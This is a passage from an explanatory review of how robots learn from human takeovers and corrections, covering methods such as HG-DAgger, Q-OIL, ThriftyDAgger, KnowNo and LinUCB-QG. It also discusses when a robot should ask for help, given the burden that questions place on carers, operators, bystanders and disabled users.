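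*ROVE* therefore divides each takeover into a stage where the operator adjusts and a stage where the task progresses again. Its critic learns from the robot's attempts, the human takeovers and videos of people doing similar tasks with their own hands. The critic gives extra weight to the better outcomes in this data, because an average would also include much of the fumbling. The policy then learns which action sequences the critic rated highly.

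Over three rounds of attempts and corrections, successes rose from 9 to 16 in 20 trials at the whiteboard (45 to 80 per cent) and from 17 to 26 in 30 trials at the toaster (56.7 to 86.7 per cent). The policy trained with HG-DAgger, which copied all the human takeovers, did worse on both tasks than a policy trained only on the original demonstrations, and it often hesitated as the operators had. The corrections therefore contained useful information, but the robot had to separate it from the operators' fumbling.

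*ROVE* also did better on average than a version of RECAP trained on the same robot data, which counted every human action after the adjustment stage as good. That baseline comes from *ROVE* itself, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well π\*0.6 works on its own robots with its own data. *ROVE*'s results also depended on training details. In one whiteboard test, treating the start of the takeover as the start of the recovery cut success from 65 to 50 per cent, a difference of only three trials in 20.

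### How good are people's corrections?

Copying people's corrections would be enough for a robot if people took over at the right moments and acted well. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested both assumptions with eight people familiar with teleoperation. Each person supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks, watching two camera views and taking over with a SpaceMouse, a knob pushed and twisted to move the arm. The researchers also trained a strong policy for each task to estimate how far the robot was from success in any situation and how good each possible action was.

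Just before a person took over, the robot's recent progress had usually stalled or reversed, but its latest action was about as good as at other times. Someone supervising the feeding arm might likewise ignore one poor stab at a carrot but take over after the fork had circled the plate for several seconds. By then, the action that caused the trouble may be well in the past, so a robot that links the takeover to its last action may learn to avoid the wrong one.

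People were often slow once they took over from the robot. Teegavarapu and colleagues estimated how many more steps the task would take after each human action, then divided that by the number it would take after the best available action, so a perfect action would score 1. The average was 1.91 for ordinary human demonstrations and 3.16 for interventions. Progress was slower than a near-expert's in 83 per cent of takeovers, and in 30.1 per cent the robot ended up further from success than when the person took control.

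The human action was better than the one the robot would have taken in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections. This is strong evidence against treating each human action as the right answer. Takeovers can still be useful, because even a person who moves slowly can free a robot that would otherwise stay stuck.

The scores come from a computer's estimates of the best action, which may favour the strong policy's way of doing the task. If that policy grasps a can from the right, a sensible grasp from the left may score poorly. The participants also had a limited controller and watched a screen instead of a real robot. However, the operators in *ROVE* hesitated with a real robot, and Yan and colleagues report that an operator inserted the disk only about 40 per cent of the time at the default sensitivity.

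Many researchers develop their algorithms with simulated people, so wrong assumptions about when people intervene can affect which algorithm seems best. Teegavarapu and colleagues built a simulated supervisor that is more likely to intervene when progress stalls. Tests with this supervisor ranked six learning algorithms in the same order as trials with four real people. Tests with a simulated supervisor that reacted to single bad actions produced a different order, which favoured HG-DAgger. The new model still predicts individual interventions poorly, as people intervened at only 17.5 per cent of the moments when it predicted they would.

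Correcting a robot after an error can teach it unnecessary movements, because the person demonstrates how to recover as well as how to do the task. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, noticed that policies trained on such corrections often made recovery movements when nothing had gone wrong. They gave the operator a headset that showed where the arm was about to go, so the operator could take over before a mistake. Policies trained on these earlier corrections made needless recovery movements about a tenth as often.

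Earlier corrections did not reliably raise success rates when the policy only copied them. With each policy trained on five attempts that included corrections, early corrections did better than late ones on two tasks, worse on one and equally well on the fourth. Jiang and colleagues then trained the policy to prefer each movement the person made over the one it had planned. With the same early corrections, this raised success from 40 to 68 per cent at folding a towel and from 28 to 52 per cent at putting a carrot in a pot and covering it, but made little or no difference on the other two tasks. Each figure comes from 25 trials.

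Training a robot to copy human corrections had very uneven effects across tasks, even with a large pretrained model. After five corrected attempts, the model's success at putting a lemon in a drawer rose from 0 to 68 per cent in one condition and from 0 to 80 per cent in another. Its success at folding a towel rose by at most 4 percentage points, and in one carrot condition its success fell from 56 to 48 per cent. That fall was two trials in 25 and may be chance, but the gains on the towel were no larger. An average over these tasks would hide how much the effect varied.

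### When human input stops helping

The quality of a person's corrections matters most when the robot copies them. Teegavarapu and colleagues trained robots with simulated supervisors of different abilities. Methods that copied interventions did nearly as well as any other when the supervisor always succeeded at the task, but much worse than the others when the supervisors succeeded only 42 to 58 per cent of the time. A person who is barely better than the robot can still show it something new to try, but the robot needs some other way to judge whether the attempt worked.

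Q-OIL, Teegavarapu and colleagues' method, treats a human takeover as a hint about where to explore. The robot receives its usual reward for completing the task, plus a small bonus for the actions the person took. A separate estimate without the bonus prevents the robot from also crediting the mistakes that led to the takeover. As takeovers become rarer, they make up a smaller share of the data, so the bonus matters less and the robot learns mainly from the reward for completing the task.

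In a test where two real robot arms had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, Q-OIL succeeded in 50 per cent of 30 trials, while a method that combines copying and reinforcement learning succeeded in none. During training, Q-OIL needed 17 human takeovers, covering 18.1 per cent of the steps, and the other method needed 36, covering 25.2 per cent. On a second task, pouring coffee beans from a test tube, Q-OIL succeeded in 70 per cent of trials and the other method in 30 per cent, but over only ten trials each. Q-OIL therefore got better results with less human control, at least on these two tasks.

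Corrections can also become less useful because the robot has found its own way of doing the task. In the study of eight supervisors, the final policies generally chose different actions from the ones people had shown in the same situations, and by the computer's estimates those choices were at least as good as the people's. If a robot has learned to grasp a can from the right and its supervisor keeps grasping from the left, a policy that copies both may not settle on either side. Yan and colleagues advise operators to refine what the policy is already doing, such as by making a grasp more precise, rather than introduce a new approach halfway through.

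As a robot improves, people have fewer useful corrections to make. In the last round of the HG-DAgger driving experiment, the expert gave fewer labels because the policy was avoiding trouble on its own. In TIDE's screwdriver session, the share of steps under human control fell after the early attempts, although Gu and colleagues caution that learning may not be the only reason. The remaining failures may be rare enough that a person has to watch many good attempts to correct one bad one. One response is to have the robot choose when to call for help.

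A robot may need its supervisor for the whole session, even after it has stopped learning much from corrections, because the supervisor also does other work. Q-OIL's supervisors reset each real-world task by hand, and TIDE's operator had to confirm every success before the robot could learn from it.

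## When does helping a robot become a burden?

A robot that asks for help only when it needs it leaves its helper free between requests, but each request interrupts whatever the helper is doing. Suppose a carer is filling in a medication chart while a feeding arm serves someone lunch, and the arm asks whether the pale lump on the left is potato. Answering takes a second, but the carer first has to take in the question and look at the plate. If the fork has fallen on the floor, they also have to get up, fetch it and wash it. Afterwards they have to find their place in the chart. By the fifth question they may be irritated, even if each one was reasonable.

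The carer has spent time, attention and physical effort, has had other work interrupted, and is annoyed. A person who takes control of the robot also has to switch between watching and steering, which is why the humanoid's operators in *ROVE* often hesitated at the start of a takeover. These burdens can rise and fall separately. A one-word answer can break the carer's concentration even though it takes almost no time, while ten minutes of steering interrupts them only once. Software can easily log time and count takeovers, but researchers mostly have to ask people about attention and annoyance.

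### Measuring workload

Researchers often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed at NASA in the 1980s. After a task, people rate it on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (how rushed they felt), performance (how well they think they did), effort and frustration. Each scale runs from 0 to 100, and lower numbers mean less workload or, for performance, a better result. In the original version, people also compare the scales in pairs to show which mattered more, and these choices determine how much each scale counts in the average. Many researchers skip this step and use the plain average, called Raw TLX.

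An average workload score can hide high frustration. A helper who rates frustration at 80 and everything else at 20 scores 30, the same as one who rates every scale at 30, but the first may refuse to help again. Because performance is one of the scales, someone who did very little can also score higher if they think the task went badly.

The answers are self-reports, usually from memory, and two people may score the same experience differently, so they are most useful for comparing two systems that the same people have tried. Even then, participants can often guess which system the researchers hope will do better. A single score for a whole session also can't show which of the robot's questions annoyed the person.

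Still, the questionnaire can reveal burdens that don't show up in performance figures. In *Efficient Human-Robot Interaction for Robust Autonomy in Task Execution*, Banerjee and Chernova (2018) found that when a robot saved its requests for people's free moments, they did their own work equally well but reported a higher workload, probably because they had less time to rest.

### Robots that ask while they learn

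In active learning, a robot chooses which examples it wants a person to label. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) had 24 people teach a humanoid robot called Simon to recognise simple pictures made of two paper shapes, one above the other. The 24 shapes varied in colour, outline and size, and could form 552 different pairs. A "house", for example, was any pink triangle above any square. The teacher laid out a pair and either told Simon whether it was a house or tested Simon by asking.

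Simon's software kept every rule that fitted the examples so far. A pair has six features (the colour, outline and size of each piece), and any combination of them might matter, so 64 rules are still possible after one example of a house. The most informative question is about a pair on which the remaining rules are evenly split, because either answer rules out half of them, and six such answers leave only one rule.

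A teacher who knows the rule can do even better. A second house that changes all three irrelevant features cuts the 64 rules to eight. Three near misses, each with one essential feature wrong, then cut the eight to one. But it is hard to keep track of what the robot has and hasn't seen. When Simon asked no questions, only six of the 24 people taught it exactly the right rule.

Each person taught Simon in four ways, with a different picture each time:

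- **No questions:** the person chose every example.
- **Constant questions:** Simon requested a new example each time the person labelled one.
- **Occasional questions:** Simon asked only if the last example had taught it nothing, or if more than 80 per cent of the possible pairs would teach it nothing.
- **Invited questions:** Simon asked only when the person said, "Do you have any questions?"

Simon got more accurate results with all three kinds of questioning than with no questions, and needed fewer labelled examples to find the right rule. Cakmak and colleagues found no significant difference in learning between constant, occasional and invited questions, though they suspect the three might differ on a harder task.

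Simon's questions did not save people a significant amount of time. When the robot asked questions, teachers underestimated how much it had learned and kept teaching after it had the right rule. When it asked none, they overestimated its progress and tended to stop too early. Questions show teachers what the robot doesn't know, but teachers also need some sign that it has finished learning.

Some people disliked being bombarded with constant questions or felt peripheral, while one found this version "really easy because I didn't have to think". On a scale from 1 (the teacher had complete control) to 7 (Simon did), constant questions scored 4.46, and people felt significantly more in control in every other version. When asked to choose between occasional and invited questions, two thirds preferred to invite questions themselves. The other third liked occasional questions because they took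 less effort and seemed more balanced. Nobody had to choose between these versions and constant questions, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would have rejected the constant ones.

The researchers told participants that they could ignore Simon's questions. People answered a larger share of them when Simon asked constantly than when it asked occasionally or only when invited, which was the opposite of what the researchers expected. One likely reason for the result is that Simon could ask for only one piece to be swapped at a time, so it sometimes needed two swaps to reach a useful pair and learned nothing from the pair in between. Such pointless questions were more common in the versions where Simon asked less, and people often noticed and declined them. A robot may therefore lose people's cooperation by asking pointless questions as well as by asking too many.

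The design leaves some doubt about these comparisons. Everyone started with the version without questions, so they had more practice by the time Simon began to ask. Each version also had its own picture, and some people found certain pictures more intuitive than others. *Transparent Active Learning for Robots* (Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz, 2010) describes an earlier pilot, which had also suggested that questions could help a robot learn but upset the balance between it and its teacher. In both experiments, teaching was the participants' only job, so Simon's questions did not interrupt any other work.

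### Which questions are easy to answer?

The effort of answering a question also depends on what the robot asks for. In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) distinguish three types of question. In a label question, the robot performs the task and asks whether it did it correctly. In a demonstration question, it sets up a situation and asks the person to show it what to do from there. In a feature question, it asks about one aspect of the task, such as whether the angle of a bottle matters.

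To see which types of question people use themselves, the researchers showed 12 participants videos of four made-up tasks, such as stacking coloured circles in a certain order. Participants then asked whatever they needed to know before trying each task. They asked about 41 questions each, in sessions of about 25 minutes. Feature questions made up 82 per cent, label questions 14 per cent and demonstration questions 4 per cent. Most questions could be answered with yes or no. People often held up an object or acted out a movement to show what they meant.

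In a second experiment, 18 other people taught Simon to pour cereal, add salt to a salad and pour a soft drink, by moving its arm through each action. Simon then asked two scripted questions about each skill. The table gives the average time in seconds that Simon took to ask and the person took to answer. The totals are sums of those averages.

| Type of question | Asking | Answering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
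| Label ("Can I pour cereal like this?") | 14.1 | 3.3 | 17.4 |
| Demonstration ("Can you show me how to add salt from here?") | 7.4 | 24.1 | 31.5 |
| Feature ("Can I pour at different heights?") | 9.6 | 7.2 | 16.8 |

Label questions are quick to answer, but the person first has to watch Simon pour the cereal, so the whole exchange takes about as long as a feature question. A label question can also make extra work, because the robot may spill the cereal when it tries a bad way of pouring. Feature questions took longer to answer partly because some participants misunderstood them and the experimenter had to step in. Without those cases, answers took 4.1 seconds on average.

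Thirteen of the 18 participants considered the feature questions the smartest. Ten found label questions the easiest to answer, five chose feature questions and three chose demonstrations, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). Each type of question always went with the same skill, so pouring cereal may simply have been easier to judge than pouring a drink.

Yes-or-no questions save effort partly because the answers leave out conditions. One participant explained afterwards, "I said yes, but that would only work for a full box of cereal". If Simon had acted on that yes with a half-empty box, someone would have had to correct it later. Cakmak and Thomaz recommend that robots also understand answers such as "sometimes".

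### Asking people who have other work

Unlike Simon's teachers, who had come to the laboratory to teach it, the people who helped CoBot, a wheeled robot at Carnegie Mellon University, were in the building to do their own jobs. CoBot could deliver things and guide visitors, but it had no arms, so it could not press a lift button. Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso (2010), in *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction*, proposed that the robot serve the people in a building and ask them for help with what it could not do. Several occupants were willing to help, but they were not its supervisors, and the robot had to find them first.

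Someone who is already waiting for the lift can press a button for the robot with almost no effort, but someone at a desk has to stop working and walk to the lift and back. If the robot waits by the lift, it may save that person the trip, but its delivery will be late if nobody comes.

In *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, Rosenthal and Veloso (2021) surveyed potential helpers about how far they would walk, when the robot could interrupt them and how often they would help. They used the answers to design a planning algorithm that weighs the robot's costs against people's preferences. The robot first waits for a while where it needs help. If nobody comes, it chooses an office to visit, and if the person there is out or unwilling, it makes a new plan. In simulation and on the real robot, the algorithm limited how many people the robot interrupted in their offices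 and helped it finish tasks sooner than if it had waited indefinitely.

How often each person is asked matters because the most convenient helper for the robot is often the same person every time. A robot that only minimised its own travel would keep going to the office nearest the lift. If it made 20 trips a day and each took two minutes of someone's time, one person would lose 40 minutes a day, while 20 people taking turns would lose two minutes each. Most people would probably tolerate taking turns for longer. A survey can't establish how much longer, because people who are happy to help in principle may change their minds after the tenth request.

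### Fewer switches of control

One way to reduce the burden of helping a learning robot is to switch control less often. An early example is LazyDAgger, which Hoque and colleagues published in 2021. It builds on a method that estimates how far the robot's next action would differ from the person's. That method gives the person control when the difference rises above a threshold and returns control to the robot when it falls below the same threshold, so control can switch every few moments if the difference hovers around that value.

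LazyDAgger uses two thresholds. The person takes over when the estimated difference rises above the higher one, and the robot resumes control only when the difference falls below the lower one. Suppose the estimated differences over seven steps are 1, 4, 2, 4, 2, 4 and 1 centimetres. With a single threshold of 3 centimetres, the person controls three steps and control changes hands six times. With thresholds of 3 and 1.5 centimetres, control changes hands only twice, but the person controls five steps.

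Fewer switches can therefore mean more steering. In this example, the person avoids four switches but steers for two more steps, which is worthwhile if one switch takes more than half as much effort as one step of steering. That is probably true for a supervisor who has to put on a headset and match a humanoid's pose, but it might not be for someone already holding a joystick and watching closely.

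### Giving part of the work to an assistant

Software can also do some of the steering. In *Easy-IIL*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the work of operating a robot. They note that earlier researchers mostly tried to reduce the work of watching one. In their method, a person demonstrates a task once. A program called the assistant expert then finds the objects in new camera images, works out how each has moved or turned since the demonstration, and adjusts the recorded movement to match. The assistant supplies the next nine demonstrations, and the person takes over only when it is about to fail.

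A policy trained on those demonstrations then practises in four rounds of five attempts. Software switches at random between the policy and the assistant. The assistant's chance of acting starts at 70 per cent and falls to about 24 per cent by the last round. Near objects, however, the assistant always acts because mistakes are more likely there. The policy learns from the actions of the person and the assistant, but not from its own.

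Ten people used Easy-IIL on two simulated tasks, and five of them also used it to hang a real cup on a holder and to put a toy duck in a cooker and close the cooker. The study compared Easy-IIL with HG-DAgger, Sirius and a third method, all of which needed a person to give every initial demonstration and every correction. Average success rates differed by less than 4 per cent, but the human share of the recorded actions was nine to ten times smaller with Easy-IIL.

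Reported workload fell much less steeply. On the duck task, the average Raw TLX score was 81.7 with the least demanding of the older methods and 38.3 with Easy-IIL. Scores on the other three tasks also fell by slightly more than half. One plausible reason is that people still had to watch the robot and be ready to step in, which the share of recorded actions doesn't measure. Participants also knew how much they had operated the robot under each method, which may have influenced their ratings.

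With the amount of data used in these comparisons, the policy did not yet outperform the assistant. In simulation, the assistant alone put a basketball through a hoop in 91.7 per cent of attempts, while the policy succeeded in 90 per cent after 30 demonstrations and 97.8 per cent after 80. The saving in labour is therefore most useful to someone who wants enough data for the policy to outperform the assistant. The assistant also relies on objects keeping their shape, so it would probably help little with folding towels.

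### Who bears the cost?

Ten seconds of helping a robot can be a minor task for one person but a serious imposition on another. A company with paid operators pays for those ten seconds and for the time the operators need to return to other work, so it has good reason to remove as many questions as it can without making the robot worse. Operators may also want fewer questions if answering them is tiring, although a job made up only of waiting for rare problems leads to boredom and lost vigilance.

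Bystanders who help a robot are unpaid and often get no benefit. CoBot's helpers could at least use its deliveries, but a pedestrian who frees a delivery robot from a kerb is working for a company and its customer. Yu et al. (2024) describe persuading bystanders to give their time and put up with disruption as a major challenge for robots in cities. They designed playful requests to make helping more enjoyable. Such requests may make people more willing to help, but the task is still unpaid and takes just as long, and people in a hurry still need an easy way to refuse.

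A disabled user benefits most from a good answer but may also find it the hardest to give. For someone who speaks slowly or operates a switch with their chin, answering a yes-or-no question can take much longer than the three seconds Simon's teachers needed, and a demonstration may be impossible. A diner who depends on a feeding arm to eat also can't ignore it as easily as an office worker can ignore CoBot.

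But the same question may also let the diner choose what to eat next. Some users would rather make that effort than lose control, and some of Simon's teachers enjoyed answering its questions. If an operator in another city chose between carrots and chicken to spare the diner a question, they would also take away a decision the diner might want to make. Few diners would mind if the operator answered a question about whether the camera is out of focus.

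## How should a robot decide when to ask or defer?

Suppose a robot arm feeding someone is unsure whether to spear a slice of banana from straight above or at an angle. It can try one and perhaps squash the banana, or it can ask the diner. Asking makes sense if the answer is likely to improve the result enough to justify the burden on the diner.

### The basic rule

Say the arm succeeds with probability p if it acts alone and with probability q if it gets help. A success is worth V, a failure is worth nothing, and a question costs c. The cost covers the helper's time, effort and annoyance, in the same units as V. On average, acting alone is worth pV and asking is worth qV − c, so the arm should ask when

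(q − p)V > c

For example, let V = 1, q = 0.95 and c = 0.1, so asking is worth 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85. If p = 0.7, acting alone is worth 0.70, so the arm should ask. If p = 0.9, acting alone is worth 0.90, so the arm should act alone. The two choices are equally good at p = 0.85.

Some failures are worse than doing nothing, such as a fork that hits the diner's teeth. V must then be the full difference in value between success and failure. If success is worth 1 and failure is worth −2, V is 3, and even an arm with p = 0.9 should ask, because help now adds 0.05 × 3 = 0.15.

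The arm doesn't know p, so it has to estimate it. Its confidence is calibrated if, for example, it succeeds 90 per cent of the time when its estimate is 0.9. Errors in confidence only matter if they put the estimate on the wrong side of 0.85, the average result of asking. If the arm estimates 0.9 when the true figure is 0.7, it acts alone and gets 0.70 on average instead of 0.85. If it estimates 0.7 when the true figure is 0.9, it asks needlessly and gets 0.85 instead of 0.90. But an estimate of 0.5 when the true figure is 0.7 does no harm, because the arm should ask in both cases.

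The penalty for asking a question can also rise during a meal. Suppose it starts at 0.10 and increases by 0.06 with each question. An arm with p = 0.7 on every bite should ask three times, at penalties of 0.10, 0.16 and 0.22, and then stop, because a fourth question would carry a penalty of 0.28 and gain only 0.25.

The rising penalty for asking is also a reason to save questions for later. If p = 0.8 on the first bite, a question gains 0.15 and carries a penalty of 0.10, so the basic rule favours asking. But if the arm will certainly have to ask about a harder bite later, the early question raises the later one's penalty from 0.10 to 0.16. Adding that 0.06 increase to the early question's own 0.10 gives a total penalty of 0.16, more than the 0.15 it gains.

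The basic rule also leaves out what the arm learns from an answer. At p = 0.9, asking loses 0.05 on the current bite. If the answer raises the arm's own success rate to 0.95 on later slices, the next slice makes up the loss and every slice after that adds a gain.

In practice, c is the hardest number to find. Some researchers avoid needing it by fixing how often the robot may ask or how often it must succeed, while others try to predict c.

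### Asking within a budget

Supervisors can often say how many interruptions they will accept, even if they cannot put a value on each one. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) lets the supervisor set a limit on interruptions, such as 1 per cent of the robot's time steps, and the software determines when to interrupt within that limit.

The robot starts with a policy trained on ordinary demonstrations. The software also trains several versions of this policy, each on a different random sample of the data, and compares their actions. If the actions differ widely, the situation is probably new, so the robot has no good example to copy.

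A test for novelty can miss situations that are familiar but dangerous. For example, every demonstration with a feeding arm may include moving the fork towards a mouth, where a small error matters far more than in mid-air. ThriftyDAgger therefore also tests for risk. It trains a separate model to estimate how likely the policy is to reach its goal from the current situation, counting later successes for less. The risk is 1 minus this estimate.

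The software sets the thresholds from the novelty and risk of all the situations the robot has visited. With a budget of 1 per cent, only the most novel 1 per cent of those situations exceed the novelty threshold, and the riskiest 1 per cent exceed the risk threshold. The robot calls the supervisor when a situation exceeds either threshold. The supervisor keeps control until the robot's intended action is close to their own and the estimated risk is below its median. The policy then trains on the supervisor's actions.

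Either the novelty test or the risk test can trigger a call for help, so the robot can use about twice its budget. In one simulated task with a budget of 1 per cent, novelty triggered calls on 1.15 per cent of steps and risk on 0.79 per cent.

In that task, the robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. After training, ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded without help in 73 of 100 trials. The policy from HG-DAgger, in which the person decides when to take over, succeeded in 57, and LazyDAgger's succeeded in 48. Without either the novelty test or the risk test, ThriftyDAgger's result fell to 49. When the trained robot could still call for help, it succeeded in all 20 trials.

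The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the requests' timing. In successful training attempts, ThriftyDAgger had fewer human takeovers than HG-DAgger (an average of 0.88 against 1.49). But the takeovers were longer, and the person performed more actions overall (43.6 against 20.3). Some of the improvement may therefore come from having more human actions to copy.

Hoque and colleagues also asked ten people to look after three simulated robots and play a card-matching game between the robots' requests for help. With ThriftyDAgger, the players found an average of 33 pairs of cards and the robots completed 9.2 tasks, compared with 21 pairs and 5.1 tasks with LazyDAgger. The evidence is weaker for a real surgical robot that had to wind a cable around four pegs, where ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded alone in 12 of 15 trials and HG-DAgger's in 10.

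### Asking less as the robot improves

A robot with a fixed budget of requests for help may keep asking after it has learned the task, because some situations will always be its riskiest 1 per cent. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) presents AIM, a method in which the robot asks less often as it improves.

In AIM, a person first watches the robot and takes over when they see fit, and a model learns from this to predict when they would intervene. For each situation in which the person acted, the model is trained to score the person's action −1. If the action the robot would take now differs from the person's by more than a set amount, the model is trained to score it +1. Further training spreads these scores to earlier moments, so the robot can ask for help before it makes a mistake. The robot asks when its intended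 action scores above a threshold, and stops asking when its action is close enough to the person's. As the policy comes to match the person, fewer of its actions are labeled +1 and the robot asks less often.

Cai and colleagues report a 40 per cent improvement over ThriftyDAgger in the burden of human takeovers and in learning efficiency, on simulated driving and grid-world tasks. In one driving example, the car in front suddenly turned right. The person thought an intervention was needed, but a measure of disagreement between policies, like ThriftyDAgger's novelty test, did not indicate this. The example shows why novelty alone is not enough, though it doesn't show whether ThriftyDAgger's risk test would have caught the danger.

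AIM relies on differences between human and robot actions, which can be a poor guide to danger. Hoque and colleagues point out that a large difference may be harmless while a gripper moves through empty space, but not while it is grasping something. The people Teegavarapu and colleagues studied also tended to take over when progress stalled rather than in response to a single bad action. AIM may therefore be better suited to driving, where one wrong movement can quickly cause a crash, than to slower work with a robot arm.

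### Asking when several actions are plausible

A robot may be perfectly able to carry out an instruction but not know what the person meant. If somebody says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls on the counter, one metal and one plastic, a language model may confidently choose the metal one. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, present KnowNo, a method that lets the user choose a success rate in advance and makes the robot ask often enough to reach it. KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets a threshold using past examples with known answers. It works as follows:

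1. A language model reads the instruction and a description of the scene, then lists four possible actions. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. The probability it gives to each letter becomes that option's score.
3. The software compares the scores with a threshold that it has calculated from the past examples, and keeps every option that scores high enough.
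4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person to choose.

Suppose there are 99 past examples and the user wants a success rate of 85 per cent. For each example, the software subtracts the right answer's score from 1, so a high result means the model scored the right answer low. It sorts the 99 results from lowest to highest and takes the 85th. If that is 0.8, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 0.2. If the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal one 0.30, both remain and the robot asks. If they score 0.75 and 0.15, only the plastic bowl remains and the robot puts it in the microwave.

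This works because a new scenario from the same source as the examples is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions in the sorted list. In 85 of them, the right answer scores high enough to stay among the options. The robot then either chooses it or offers it to the person, who picks it if they answer correctly. In their experiments, Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and a slightly stricter threshold, which gave them 99 per cent confidence that the guarantee would hold for that particular set of examples.

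The guarantee doesn't depend on the language model's confidence being accurate. When Ren and colleagues used GPT-3.5, the model was biased towards options D and E, but KnowNo still met its target of 85 per cent. To do so, it asked for help in 86 per cent of scenarios, compared with 67 per cent with Google's PaLM-2L. With this method, a robot using a badly calibrated model asks people more questions instead of making more errors.

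In a task with five independent steps, a robot with an 85 per cent chance of being right at each step would get all five right only 44 per cent of the time. KnowNo therefore gives each example sequence the score of the correct step the robot was least confident about, and sets one threshold for whole sequences.

Ren and colleagues tested this version on a real arm that sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences. The target success rate was 75 per cent, and the arm completed the task in 74 per cent of 50 trials, compared with 38 per cent when it never asked for help. But it asked at 58 per cent of steps and at least once in 92 per cent of trials. Under a simpler rule with the same planning success, it asked at 72 per cent of steps and in every trial. KnowNo reduced the number of questions, but somebody still had to be available in almost every trial.

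The guarantee covers only the choice of action. In an office kitchen, a mobile robot chose the right plan 87 per cent of the time but completed only 76 per cent of its tasks. The method assumes that the description of the scene is correct, that the robot can carry out its chosen action, and that people answer truthfully. It also needs labelled examples that resemble the robot's future work, and labelling 400 took one and a half to four hours.

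An average success rate can also hide bad results for unusual requests. If 80 per cent of requests are easy and the robot gets 95 per cent of them right, it will meet a target of 85 per cent even if it gets only 45 per cent of the hard ones right. KnowNo also doesn't account for the burden of asking a question. The robot asks whenever more than one option remains, even if the person is busy and a mistake would hardly matter.

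### Predicting the burden of a question

In *To Ask or Not To Ask* (2024), Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues tried to predict how much a question from a feeding arm would burden the diner. The arm picks up unfamiliar food with a fork, which it can hold at three tilts and turn in two directions, giving it six ways to spear each piece. It can also ask the diner which way to use. The researchers treat this as a contextual bandit, a learning problem in which the robot sees a situation, chooses one action and finds out only how that action turned out.

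Their method, LinUCB-QG, estimates each pick-up's chance of success from an image of the food. Each estimate has a margin of uncertainty, which is wide if the arm has rarely tried that pick-up on similar food. The software takes the two pick-ups with the highest estimates and calculates how much better the second could be than the first in the worst case. Suppose the estimates are 0.7 and 0.6, each with a margin of 0.2. The second could be as high as 0.8 and the first as low as 0.5, so the gap is 0.3. If both margins were 0.05, the gap would be zero.

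A separate model predicts the diner's workload if the arm asks now, given the questions the arm has already asked. The arm asks when the gap is greater than the predicted workload times a weight that the designers tune. With a weight of 0.5 and a gap of 0.3, the arm asks if the predicted workload is 0.4, but not if it is 0.7. If the arm doesn't ask, it uses the pick-up method whose margin has the highest upper end, so it sometimes tries methods it knows little about.

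This resembles the basic rule, except that the gap replaces (q − p)V and the weighted workload replaces c. The gap is a rough substitute because it measures how badly the arm might choose between its top two options and ignores the other four pick-ups.

To train the workload model, Banerjee and colleagues ran an online study with 14 people who had mobility limitations, three occupational therapists who simulated such limitations, and 89 people without limitations. Every minute or two, participants responded to an imaginary robot by answering a multiple-choice question, drawing a box around a piece of food or explaining why the robot had failed. Between questions, they had nothing to do, did simple sums or transcribed a video. They rated their workload after each question on a modified NASA-TLX. The score combined mental demand, time pressure and effort but left out frustration.

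### Fewer questions, less food

Banerjee and colleagues then tested a real arm with 19 people, 18 of whom had no mobility limitations. Each plate held a piece of banana, a carrot and a piece of cantaloupe, and the arm had three attempts at each. LinUCB-QG picked up an average of 2.53 pieces per plate, 26 per cent more than the 2.00 picked up by a method that never asked. A method that always asked picked up the most, at 2.68 pieces, but LinUCB-QG's effect on workload was 47 per cent smaller. LinUCB-QG asked 1.74 questions per plate instead of three, mostly about the banana.

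These diners answered by voice and had no other task, so the questions probably bothered them less than they would have while talking with someone or watching television. The one participant with a mobility limitation, a 46-year-old with multiple sclerosis, reported low workload with all three methods. The researchers suggest this may be because the participant often asks people for help in daily life.

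In simulation, the method's behaviour depended heavily on whose workload it was predicting. The table shows the results for LinUCB-QG with three workload models. Task reward is roughly the success rate per attempt. Always asking scored 0.727 on this measure, and never asking scored 0.292. The combined score weights task reward at 70 per cent and keeping workload down at 30 per cent.

| People behind the workload model | Foods the arm asked about | Task reward | Combined score | Combined score, always asking | Combined score, never asking |
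|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without limitations | 87% | 0.670 | 0.593 | 0.591 | 0.354 |
| Both groups | 67% | 0.503 | 0.376 | 0.359 | 0.343 |
| With limitations, and therapists | 33% | 0.336 | 0.342 | 0.359 | 0.354 |

With the model based on people with limitations and the therapists, the arm asked far fewer questions, and its task reward fell to less than half that of always asking. Its combined score was slightly lower than those of both simple methods, but the differences are well within the noise of three simulated runs. Choosing when to ask had no clear benefit here.

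The workload predictions are uncertain. The average rating was 0.40 for people with limitations and the therapists and 0.36 for everyone else, a small but statistically significant difference. Yet in simulation, always asking lowered workload by 0.27 with one group's model and raised it by 0.50 with the other's. The model for people with limitations was based on only 705 ratings, compared with 4,272 for the other model. The groups also answered different questions, because only people with limitations rated physical as well as mental demand.

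An arm that relied on this model could therefore fail to ask disabled diners questions they wouldn't have minded, and so drop more of their food. Letting each diner adjust how readily the arm asks would reduce that risk, because the arm would depend less on a prediction about a whole group.

### Choosing between kinds of help

A robot can also choose how much to involve a person in each action. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that can have a person do the action, ask for approval first, act while a person watches and can override it, or act unsupervised. The robot learns how often people approve, refuse or override it in different situations. It then estimates the total burden of each option, including the burden on the person, and chooses the option with the lowest total among those people allow.

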